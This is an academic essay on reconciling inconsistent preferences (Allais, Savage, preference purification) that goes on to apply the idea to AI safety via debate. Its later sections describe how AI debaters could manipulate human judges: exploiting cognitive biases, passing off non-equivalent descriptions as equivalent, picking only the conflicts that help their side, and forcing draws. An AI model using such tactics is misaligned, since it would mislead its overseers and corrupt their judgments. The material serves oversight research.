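A person with the Allais pattern can satisfy independence by changing either answer. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $2,500,000 be 1, and that of $500,000 be b. Under expected utility theory, a person prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, exactly when b is above 10/11. Someone for whom b is 0.95 should therefore choose Gambles 1 and 3, and someone for whom it is 0.85 should choose Gambles 2 and 4. In the Allais pattern, one answer implies that b is above 10/11 and the other that it is below, but independence requires a single value of b and doesn't determine what that value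 is.

Pawitan and Lee note that the sure-thing principle has the same limit, but they see Savage's change of mind as evidence that axioms can correct a person's preferences.

Savage chose between the two repairs by asking himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for the gamble on tickets 1 to 11. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, observe that this only added a third answer to the two that already conflicted. They see nothing wrong with Savage relying on the third because he felt surer of it, but they also see no reason to think that his reflections led him to the uniquely correct answer.

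His extra question was not neutral either, because it offers a fortune for certain, as the first situation does. If the attraction of certainty caused the conflict, it would also have influenced the answer he used to settle it. Someone who found the second situation clearer could start there, decide that 11% and 10% chances are nearly the same, and give up Gamble 1 after equally careful thought.

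### What Savage's correction establishes

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's change of mind using the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning. Broome doubts that people can reason their way from believing that rationality requires something to actually satisfying the requirement. In his account, reasoning starts from attitudes that a person already has and produces a new one, but it can't remove an old one. On this reconstruction, Savage went through four steps:

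1. He reads the gambles as odds and prizes, and prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.
2. He looks at the ticket table and supposes that one of tickets 1 to 11 wins. On that assumption he prefers Gamble 3, and on the assumption that any other ticket wins, he is indifferent.
3. He combines these attitudes and concludes that he prefers Gamble 3 overall.
4. He now has opposite preferences between the same two gambles, and the older one disappears.

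Only the third step is reasoning. In the second step, his preference for Gamble 3 came to him as spontaneously as his original preference for Gamble 4, and none of his conclusions required the original preference, rather than the new one, to disappear. He also did not argue from a belief that his preferences ought to be consistent.

Savage's case therefore shows that a person can come to satisfy the sure-thing principle by thinking about a problem, despite Broome's doubts, but it doesn't show that Savage's preference for Gamble 4 was the kind of error that would justify a policy of correcting it. Economists who want to protect people from mistakes usually look for inattention, missing information, limited ability or weak self-control. Savage had read the odds and prizes correctly, and he didn't act against his better judgment. His two preferences came from two ways of laying out the gambles.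 He sided with the ticket table, which was natural for someone whose theory is built on such tables, but other people need not share his approval of it.

Savage illustrated what he meant by an error with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage calls the temptation an error, but as Dietrich and colleagues point out, he doesn't explain why. Perhaps the price of a car makes people careless about $93.85. Or perhaps people worry too much about small sums when they consider them alone, and the man's first reaction was the better one.

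In 2001, some economists proposed that the best way to correct inconsistent choices is to interview people and lead them through steps like Savage's. Dietrich and colleagues grant that such an interview would judge people by their own standards. But they object that the preference for Gamble 4 may not be the one to disappear, and that if it does, it may come back when the person thinks in percentages again.

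Researchers can avoid part of the problem by letting participants decide how to resolve their inconsistent choices. Participants had more freedom to do this with the screens used at Cornell than with those used at Ohio State.

### Revising in order to match

Nielsen and Rehbeck allow that some people may want their choices to agree with logical principles, even if their spontaneous decisions don't. That is a real preference, and there is nothing wrong with respecting it, but it is about whether the two answers agree rather than about the gambles. Someone who wants the answers to match, but hardly cares which answer they both give, reveals little about how much risk they want to take. In the data, that person looks the same as someone who thought hard about the risk.

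Wanting answers to match isn't always sensible either. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) notes that people who dislike unknown odds can use inconsistent choices as a hedge. Suppose an urn holds black and yellow balls in unknown proportions, and someone bets on black in one question and on yellow in another about the same draw. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which question to pay for, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Someone who saw the two bets side by side and made them match would lose that protection. Still, after the experimenters prompted them to reflect, people in the same study came to see some of their choices under unknown odds as mistakes.

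Fatigue can lead people either to leave conflicts alone or to resolve them, depending on the procedure. At Ohio State, a tired participant could finish sooner by not resolving conflicts. At Cornell, unresolved conflicts came up again, so a tired student had a reason to resolve them without thinking much about how.

Some people may leave a conflict in place for reasons other than fatigue or confusion. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that a good rule will sometimes clash with a firm judgment about a particular case. A person may follow the rule on one occasion and the judgment on another without abandoning either. On this view, keeping both can be a considered position, but it doesn't give an adviser a consistent preference to act on.

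### Whether there is a settled preference to find

The argument also assumes that people have a settled preference, which their reconciled choice reveals. The economist Thomas Schelling used a classroom example that makes this doubtful. American income tax gave families relief for having children, and he asked his students whether the relief should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. They found the idea outrageous. He then pointed out that the law could instead treat a family with children as the standard case and charge childless households extra. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and the students rejected that just as firmly.

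But the relief and the surcharge are the same amount, which is the difference between what a household pays with children and what it would pay without them. Some invented figures show the conflict:

| | Tax with children | Tax without children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor household | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Rich household | $40,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |

If the tax difference between families with and without children is described as relief for parents, rich families get five times as much as poor ones, which seems unfair. If the same difference is described as a surcharge on the childless, the rich pay five times as much as the poor, which seems fair. But anyone who insists that poor families get at least as much relief as rich ones must also accept that the childless poor pay at least as large a surcharge as the childless rich.

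Seeing this conflict doesn't help students decide which answer to give up. Both answers came from the same wish to favor the poor, which supports opposite policies under the two descriptions. A student could set both questions aside and consider how much each of the four households ought to pay. That might well produce a better answer, but there is little reason to think the student had held it all along.

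The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover settled preferences from inconsistent choices "preference purification." An economist who does this treats the inconsistencies as mistakes and works out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues object that the method treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They doubt that such an agent exists.

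Their main example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. He could make himself consistent by adopting a fixed preference, but he might have to pick it arbitrarily, and the cafeteria's manager would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

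Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has almost certainly made one. But that judgment relies on an objective ranking of the offers by price, and there is no comparable ranking for cake and fruit.

Hausman replied that preference purification needs no inner agent. A purified preference describes what matters most to a real person, who can confirm or dispute the description. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we have evidence that he prefers fruit.

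Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regrets may depend on the situation as much as his choices do. When he is standing before a mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He cares about both health and small pleasures, and he weighs them differently in different situations. Asking Joe which version of himself is the true one doesn't help if his answer also depends on the situation.

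Neither side has the facts needed to settle who is right about Joe. If his judgment changes between the mirror and the cafeteria line, more questioning won't uncover a settled preference. If he says the same thing at breakfast, at the mirror and in the cafeteria line, and then takes the cake anyway, Hausman's interpretation is more convincing. A single laboratory confrontation can't distinguish these cases, because it records what a person thinks in only one setting.

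*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes two assumptions that economists use to infer what people really want from what they choose: that real preferences don't vary with context, and that consumers are sovereign. Confrontation draws on both, because the experimenter treats a difference between contexts as a possible problem but the participant decides whether and how to fix it.

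Infante and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that an adviser who needs a consistent plan can adjust a client's answers to fit a model without claiming that the client wanted exactly this all along. Similarly, a researcher mapping unemployment might have to pick one address for someone with two homes. A reconciled choice has an advantage over such an adjustment because the client made it and can object to it. That may be enough reason to use it in a retirement plan, even if it doesn't reflect a settled preference.

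### Getting closer to ideal conditions

Even a person who has a settled preference may move away from it after receiving slightly better information. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing their assumption to Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best, which holds that when an economy has several faults, correcting one can make the overall result worse. Errors in a person's thinking can offset each other in the same way. Suppose a saver exaggerates how miserable a loss would be but underestimates how likely one is. The first error makes the saver too cautious and the second too bold, so the saver may take about the right amount of risk. Correcting only the exaggeration would lead the saver to take too much risk.

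Benjamin and colleagues offer some evidence against this worry. They repeated the confrontation several times and found no sign that the direction of people's revisions changed within a session as they deliberated more. But this evidence concerns how consistent people became and how their choices shifted, and choices could shift steadily away from the answer people would give after full thought.

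Railton's account raises a further problem because it concerns what a fully informed person would want for their actual self, weaknesses included. A clear-headed saver might choose a risky fund, but if they would panic and sell everything in the first market crash, a fully informed version of them might recommend a safer one. People choosing between two gambles aren't asked to consider how they would behave later, so even a careful answer can leave this out.

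### Whether acceptance can show what is rational

Some researchers want to use these experiments to learn what people want and also which rules are rational. The psychologist Jonathan Baron rejects the second use. In his view, standards for good decisions come from analyzing what decisions are for, and they must be independent of the judgments they are used to assess. Otherwise, a bias that most people share could become part of the standard. On this view, a majority's refusal to accept an axiom would not refute it, just as common errors in addition do not refute arithmetic.

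Dietrich and colleagues think Savage would have kept the sure-thing principle even if other people rejected it after careful thought, since he regarded it as similar to a rule of logic. But he felt he should not defend a principle that conflicted with his own considered preferences, so Allais's problem troubled him.

Mongin thinks experiments can help show which rules are rational, provided they record people's considered judgments as well as their choices. He would use those judgments to identify a group of rational participants, and give special weight to the rules that group endorses. This follows Allais, who wrote of an "experimental definition of rationality". On Mongin's reading, Allais cared more about whether a person is rational than about whether a single choice is rational.

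Identifying rational participants without using the rule being tested is difficult. If experimenters count only people who obey the sure-thing principle, the results will necessarily support it. They could instead look for people who can explain both sides' arguments and give reasons that fit their own choices. But even sensibly selected participants may disagree, since the high scorers in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study were divided over the independence axiom.

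Baron's view is most convincing for dominance. Anyone who wants more money has a reason to take the gamble that pays at least as much on every ticket and more on some, no matter how many people choose the other one. The Allais problem is harder to settle by analysis alone, because Allais and Savage disagreed about whether certainty can be worth something in itself. If a good decision is one that serves a person's goals, we need to know whether certainty is one of those goals, and asking people who have understood the question seems a reasonable way to find out.

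### Tests that a reconciled answer should pass

If a reconciled answer expresses a settled preference, it should last for weeks and not depend on which description the person saw first. The person should also stand by it after hearing the best argument against it, and choose consistently with it in new cases. A stubborn prejudice could pass these tests, so passing them would not prove that an answer is reflective. But an answer that failed them would be a poor basis for advice.

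Benjamin and colleagues had students make and reconcile their choices in two sessions, weeks apart. Students' final answers agreed across the sessions a little more often than their first answers did. The researchers take this as a sign that students were moving toward the same preferences each time, not just removing conflicts in the easiest way.

However, less noise could produce the same increase. Suppose a student picks the riskier plan 70% of the time, whichever drawing is on the screen. Single answers from two sessions would agree 58% of the time. If the student instead answered three drawings in each session and settled on the plan they picked more often, the settled answers would agree 66% of the time. The settled answers would be a better guide to the student's usual leaning, but the student would not have thought any harder about risk.

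**Independence of display.** Tests of whether the display affects people's answers have had mixed results. In Lawson and colleagues' study, whichever wording came first on the page influenced both answers, though the study didn't confront people with their inconsistencies. Benjamin and colleagues showed some students the decision tree upside down and found no systematic effect on their estimated attitudes to risk. But this was a comparison between groups, so individual students might still have settled on different answers if they had seen the tree the other way up.

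*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes a design, based on Nielsen and Rehbeck's, for testing whether people are more likely to regard their choices as mistakes when they can easily see how two lotteries' payoffs line up. In Bonn, a change like this made little difference except for dominance. A more direct test for reconciled answers would vary which of a person's two conflicting answers appears first on the screen and compare the final choices. None of the main confrontation studies reports that comparison.

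Humphrey and Kruse came closest to testing whether reconciled choices survive the best counterargument. They gave Allais's argument to people whose choices were consistent, and it persuaded about a third of them. But those were people's first choices, not reconciled ones. The violators who became consistent after reading Savage's argument did not then read Allais's. If they had, and many had changed back, their reconciled choices would have reflected whichever argument they read last. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a simpler check for future experiments, which is to ask people whether they want to change a reconsidered choice back to the original.

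Some lessons carry over to new cases. People who lost money through inconsistent choices and prices gave better answers about new bets, and the Cornell students began their second session with fewer inconsistencies than their first, even though some of them faced new amounts. But people can learn to avoid conflicts without forming a view about what to choose. A stronger test would be to ask someone who has repaired an Allais pattern why they changed their answer, then give them a problem with unfamiliar prizes and no reminder. If they had made Savage's reason their own, they should apply it without help. The studies of the Allais problem did not include this step.

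Decisions outside the laboratory would be the most useful new cases to study. Benjamin and colleagues propose checking whether people's later real choices match their reconsidered answers more closely than their original ones, but they have no such data. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to the preferences that should guide advice, and they acknowledge that they have not validated this assumption.

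## Using confrontation in debates between AI systems

Like advisers and governments, companies that train AI systems need to know what people would want on reflection. They train these systems partly on human judgments about which answers are better, so a system can learn whatever makes people approve of an answer, including its wording. One proposal for getting better judgments is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. A debater could try to win by showing that the judge's verdict depends on how the question is described.

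### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate between AI systems for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, and one system's win is the other's loss.

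In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought about passports, but can follow the point once a debater raises it.

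The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by being honest. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, pick the half it disputes, and have that half divided again. After about 30 divisions, the debaters disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

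### Questions with nothing to check

A fact settles the dispute about primes, but a dispute about whether a health ministry should gamble with lives comes down to the judge's own reaction to the gamble. If the ministry gambles and everyone dies, that outcome is unlucky but doesn't show that gambling was wrong. Since no later fact can show that the judge erred, nobody can count how often debate leads judges to the right answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors.

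Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that the right answer to a question of value could be the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases. This is close to a reflective preference. But they quote Sugden's objection to the idea of an inner rational agent, and say it is unclear whether such an answer is well defined for real people.

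How well debate works therefore depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expect that biased judges who are willing to adjust once a debater reveals their bias could reach unbiased verdicts. Judges who enjoy having their bias confirmed could give more biased verdicts than they would unaided, because the debaters would learn to appeal to it. Irving and Askell think debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies and may work only for judges above some threshold of ability, but they don't know whether most people are above it.

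They also describe a way to test debate when nobody knows the right answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. The names changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants an employer should have called, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. We can use invariance as the same kind of partial check on a policy question. Even if we don't know which policy is right, a verdict that changes between two descriptions of the same decision is unreliable.

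### What debate experiments have tested

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can measure accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of an AI system. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because the people who read debates started below 50%, changing their answers at random would also have raised their accuracy, but not past 50%.

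Other recent experiments also used questions with known answers. In Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on disputed factual claims, and many of the judges already held strong beliefs about those claims. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates before an AI judge to train AI systems. In their summary, the researchers say they chose mathematics because they had the answers, and that they hope to extend the method to fuzzy tasks in the future.

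Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater exploits the judge's biases. Each of 369 participants judged an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as padding, jargon or fallacious reasoning. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average attempt might have a smaller effect.

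In the same experiment, 88 people correctly identified the side using the technique. They voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a bias may have helped them resist it, as Irving and Askell hoped. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may instead have found fault with the side they had already rejected.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, did use questions without answers. Four AI systems debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. When the debaters made their arguments simultaneously, the judge's verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time, even though the debaters changed. This suggests that the verdicts depended a good deal on the judge's starting view. The researchers could not say whether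 debate had improved the verdicts.

None of these experiments confronted judges with a conflict between their own verdicts, and apparently no published debate experiment has. The closest existing technique is cross-examination, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to Barnes and Christiano. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask whether some statement is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. This exposes a debater that gives inconsistent answers. Confrontation would test the judge in a similar way, but without erasing the judge's memory, which can't be done.

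### Showing the judge a conflict

Suppose a health ministry expects a new strain of flu to kill 1,000 people and can afford only one of two plans. Plan A uses an existing vaccine, and Plan B uses a new one that may not work.

| | Described as lives saved | Described as lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 400 people will be saved | 600 people will die |
| Plan B | An even chance that 800 are saved or that no one is | An even chance that 200 die or that 1,000 do |

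Each plan saves 400 people on average, so neither is plainly better. Debater A argues for Plan A and Debater B for Plan B. A confrontation could go like this:

1. The judge reads the question and the arguments in terms of lives saved, and chooses Plan A.
2. Debater B has the judge answer the same question in terms of lives lost. The judge chooses Plan B.
3. Debater B puts the two verdicts side by side, shows that the numbers in each row of the table add up to 1,000, and says that the judge has answered one question in two ways.
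4. Debater A replies.
5. The judge changes either verdict, changes both, or keeps both.

Without the second step, Debater B could just assert that the judge would have answered differently. Even an accurate prediction about the judge is not a conflict between choices the judge has made. If the judge chooses Plan A again, Debater B has no inconsistency to show the judge.

One of Debater A's three possible replies is to accept that the descriptions are equivalent and let the judge decide which verdict to give up.

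It can also deny that the two descriptions are equivalent, as Berkeley and Humphreys did for the disease problem, and say that doctors might still save some of the other 600. If the judge read the first description that way, the two verdicts are about different questions, and the debaters should find out which description fits the ministry's position.

Debater A can instead accept that the two wordings are equivalent and still argue for Plan A. It might say that the wording about deaths makes people so eager to avoid a certain loss that they accept an even chance of the worst result. Debater B can answer that the wording about lives saved makes the 400 survivors look like a gain to protect, even though 600 people would die under Plan A.

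These last two arguments are equally good, which is a problem for debate. If the ministry had first described the question in terms of deaths, the judge would have initially chosen Plan B, and Debater A would have used the same confrontation to attack that choice. When debaters argue about a fact, exposing a contradiction should hurt the liar more than the honest debater. Here, exposing one undermines whichever verdict came first without supporting either plan.

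The debaters would have to support their plans with reasons that don't depend on the wording. For example, 1,000 deaths might be more than twice as bad as 500, perhaps because hospitals would collapse and other patients would die too, which would favor Plan A. Or the ministry might face many similar decisions, in which case good and bad luck would tend to even out and the risk in any one of them would matter less. A confrontation could be useful if it got the judge to ask about these possibilities, but the judge could also ignore them and simply pick a verdict that removes the conflict.

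If the judge keeps both verdicts, the debate has no winner. The judge may have a considered reason for this, but the ministry still has to choose a plan.

### What could go wrong

Savage's argument and Allais's opposing one each changed many minds in Osnabrück, though each was only a few sentences on a screen. AI debaters are likely to be far more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal, discuss it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared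 with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Nobody argued the other side in those chats. In a debate, an equally capable opponent can reply, and Carro and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that this helps, at least on factual questions. But if a debater confronts the judge in the final turn, the opponent can't reply, so the confrontation is one-sided again.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds. Under those limits, they persuaded people no better than coached debaters did. A word limit would therefore make it harder for a debater to overwhelm the judge, but it would also leave less room to explain a complicated equivalence.

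A debater could also present two descriptions as equivalent when they are not. Suppose the 800 people saved under Plan B are those the vaccine protects from flu, and some of them would die of its side effects. Subtracting 800 from 1,000 still gives 200, but the two descriptions no longer refer to the same outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was inaccurate. Those claims were about policy rather than whether two descriptions match, and a judge can check a subtraction. But in a real policy dispute, the equivalence may depend on details the judge cannot check.

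When a conflict between choices depends on an axiom, as in the Allais problem, the judge may accept a rule without understanding it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite. A debater might therefore win with an invented rule, and winning with a sound one wouldn't show that the judge understood why it was sound.

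Letting debaters choose the pairs of descriptions creates a further risk. Debater B has no reason to reveal a conflict that would count against Plan B, so the judge sees only the conflicts that help one side or the other. There is evidence that AI debaters adapt to their judge. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, debaters could choose which side to defend, and they often abandoned the position they had favored earlier after reading that the judge was likely to disagree with it.

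The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns of a similar problem for debate in general. People may answer most ordinary questions correctly, while trained debaters steer them toward unusual questions that they get wrong. One proposed remedy lets the debater attacking a claim overrule a small share of the human answers, so that the claim stands only if it doesn't depend on any small set of them. When a commenter asked how to measure the share of wrong answers on questions with no known answers, the reply was that comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams would give a partial estimate.

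*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that if considering a question changes your judgment by your own standards, the new judgment is yours, even if an AI system asked it. But this holds only if the question helps you toward judgments that would survive an appropriate range of other questions. A debater trained to win chooses questions to win, so the judge might reach a verdict that another question would overturn.

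Finally, judges get tired. Irving and Askell think that training an advanced system might require thousands or tens of thousands of people to judge millions of short interactions. There is little direct evidence about how people cope with a long series of confrontations, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants left a larger share of conflicts unresolved when they faced more of them. If a judge keeps two conflicting verdicts, that choice doesn't show whether the judge is exhausted or has thought carefully and stands by both.

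### Safeguards and what they would cost

Each of these measures deals with a different weakness:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent or reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters argue about the conflict, with equal space | Judges following the only argument they hear | More reading for the judge |
| A random choice of which description comes first | One side benefiting from the first wording | Many debates before the effect of order shows |
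| Placebo pairs, in which the judge's verdicts already agree | Changes that judges make only because someone asks | Judging time spent where there is no conflict |
| An option to keep both verdicts that takes no more effort than changing one | Pressure to make verdicts match | More debates without a winner |
| A related question later, with no reminder | Verdicts that the judge can't apply to a new case | A new question for each debate, and judges who return |
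| Another judge who sees the descriptions in reverse order | Verdicts that depend on the order | Twice as many judges |

Randomizing the order is easy and keeps the first wording from favoring the same side in every debate, but it doesn't remove the first wording's influence. Results from debate experiments are mixed on which side order favors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which suggests an advantage for the first speaker. But there were only four stories, and the honest side spoke first in the same two every time, so the difference may come from the stories. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, the AI judge favored the second speaker, who could answer the first within the same round.

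Once a developer knew how often its judges change verdicts that already agree, it could use fewer placebo pairs than the Cornell experiment did. A debater that pushes hard for changes could raise that rate, so the placebo pairs should include arguments as forceful as those in real confrontations.

Checking a related question is difficult. Carro and colleagues tried this in 2026 with factual questions, asking judges about a different part of the topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For a question of value, someone must also decide which new cases are similar enough that the judge should answer them the same way, and the debaters may disagree about that too. The check would be more informative after a delay. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of talking to an AI system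 had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system trained on a verdict given right after a debate might therefore be learning an opinion that the judge will soon lose.

Adding one judge who sees the descriptions in reverse order would reveal very little, because people also disagree about risk. Suppose judges behave like the Princeton students and stick with their first answers, so that 75% are cautious if they start with lives saved and 43% if they start with lives lost. Two judges who start from different descriptions would then agree 47% of the time. If the wording had no effect and 59% of all judges were cautious, they would still agree only 52% of the time.

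A developer therefore needs groups of judges to detect the influence of the wording. With the usual statistical threshold, it would take about 36 judges for each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one at Princeton. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take nearly 400 judges for each description. Using groups of these sizes is practical for a few important questions, but not for every debate in a training run.

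### Flagging a verdict or replacing it

A developer could treat a conflict between a judge's verdicts as a warning that neither verdict is reliable, or could have the judge reconcile them and train the AI system on the result. The evidence supports the first use much better.

A judge's verdict warrants a warning if it changes between two descriptions of the same decision, even if nobody knows which verdict was better. It also matters little whether the wording caused the change or the judge was wavering, because an AI system shouldn't learn from the verdict in either case. In 2025, Carro and colleagues used such a test on the debaters rather than the judge. They dropped 155 of their 300 initial questions because at least one AI system changed its position when they paraphrased the question.

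Replacing the verdict requires evidence that the reconciled choice is better than the choices it replaces. When people answered consistently across gain and loss wordings, their answers tended to follow whichever wording they saw first. In the flu example, the confrontation casts equal doubt on both verdicts, so a judge who ends up with Plan B may have been swayed by the order of the descriptions or by the more skillful debater. Training on that verdict would teach the AI system to prefer Plan B and reward the debater for finding a pair of descriptions that persuaded the judge.

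The exception is when a conflict exposes a mistake that the judge can identify. A debater who pointed out that the Milan students had misread the death counts would have given them a good reason to change their answer, which is the kind of help debate is meant to provide. The new verdict deserves more trust because the judge has corrected a factual error, and it would deserve that trust even if the judge had never seen a second description.

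Some judges give the same verdict twice only because they remember the first one, as many of the Princeton students probably did. There is then no warning, even though the wording may have determined the verdict. Giving the descriptions to separate groups avoids this problem but, as already described, requires more judges. It also shows only that the wording affects a group's verdicts, not which judges' verdicts it changed.

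Warnings also create a bad incentive if debaters can trigger them. If neither debater earns anything when a verdict proves unreliable, a debater that expects to lose would look for a description that makes the judge waver, because a draw is better than a loss. The developer could avoid this by writing the descriptions before the debate and testing the judge without the debaters. But that would take more work, and the developer would lose the debaters' help in finding conflicts that nobody else had thought of.

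Developers could give unreliable verdicts less weight instead of discarding them all. Discarding them all would leave an AI system with little guidance on the questions that people find hardest. UK AISI lists weighting human judgments by the judge's confidence as an open research problem. Judges in Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gave probabilities rather than just naming a winner, so they could report low confidence when a debate had not helped them. After seeing both descriptions of the flu plans, a judge might give each plan 50%, which is more informative than a forced choice.

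Irving and Askell regard giving up on some questions as the most powerful option, because an AI system can recognize that it doesn't know the answer and leave the decision to further human deliberation. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, though not when a driver's brakes have failed. Leaving one verdict out of a training run does little harm, but if a ministry puts off choosing a vaccine until the flu arrives, all 1,000 people could die.

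AI judges could make these tests much cheaper, since they don't get tired and can answer each description without remembering the other, but framing can change their answers too. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items and found that, on all four types of task, they agreed with themselves less often when a request was reworded than when the wording stayed the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models reached the same majority verdict under two equivalent sets of instructions in only 15 of 20 cases. *FramingQA* (2026) reports inconsistent answers about the same facts in law, medicine, finance and robotics, but its questions contained different assumptions, so they are closer to leading questions than to equivalent descriptions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional stories barely affected the decisions of eight models when there were clear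 rules to apply, but questions of value often lack such rules. Even if an AI judge chose Plan A under both descriptions, that wouldn't show that people would choose Plan A on reflection.
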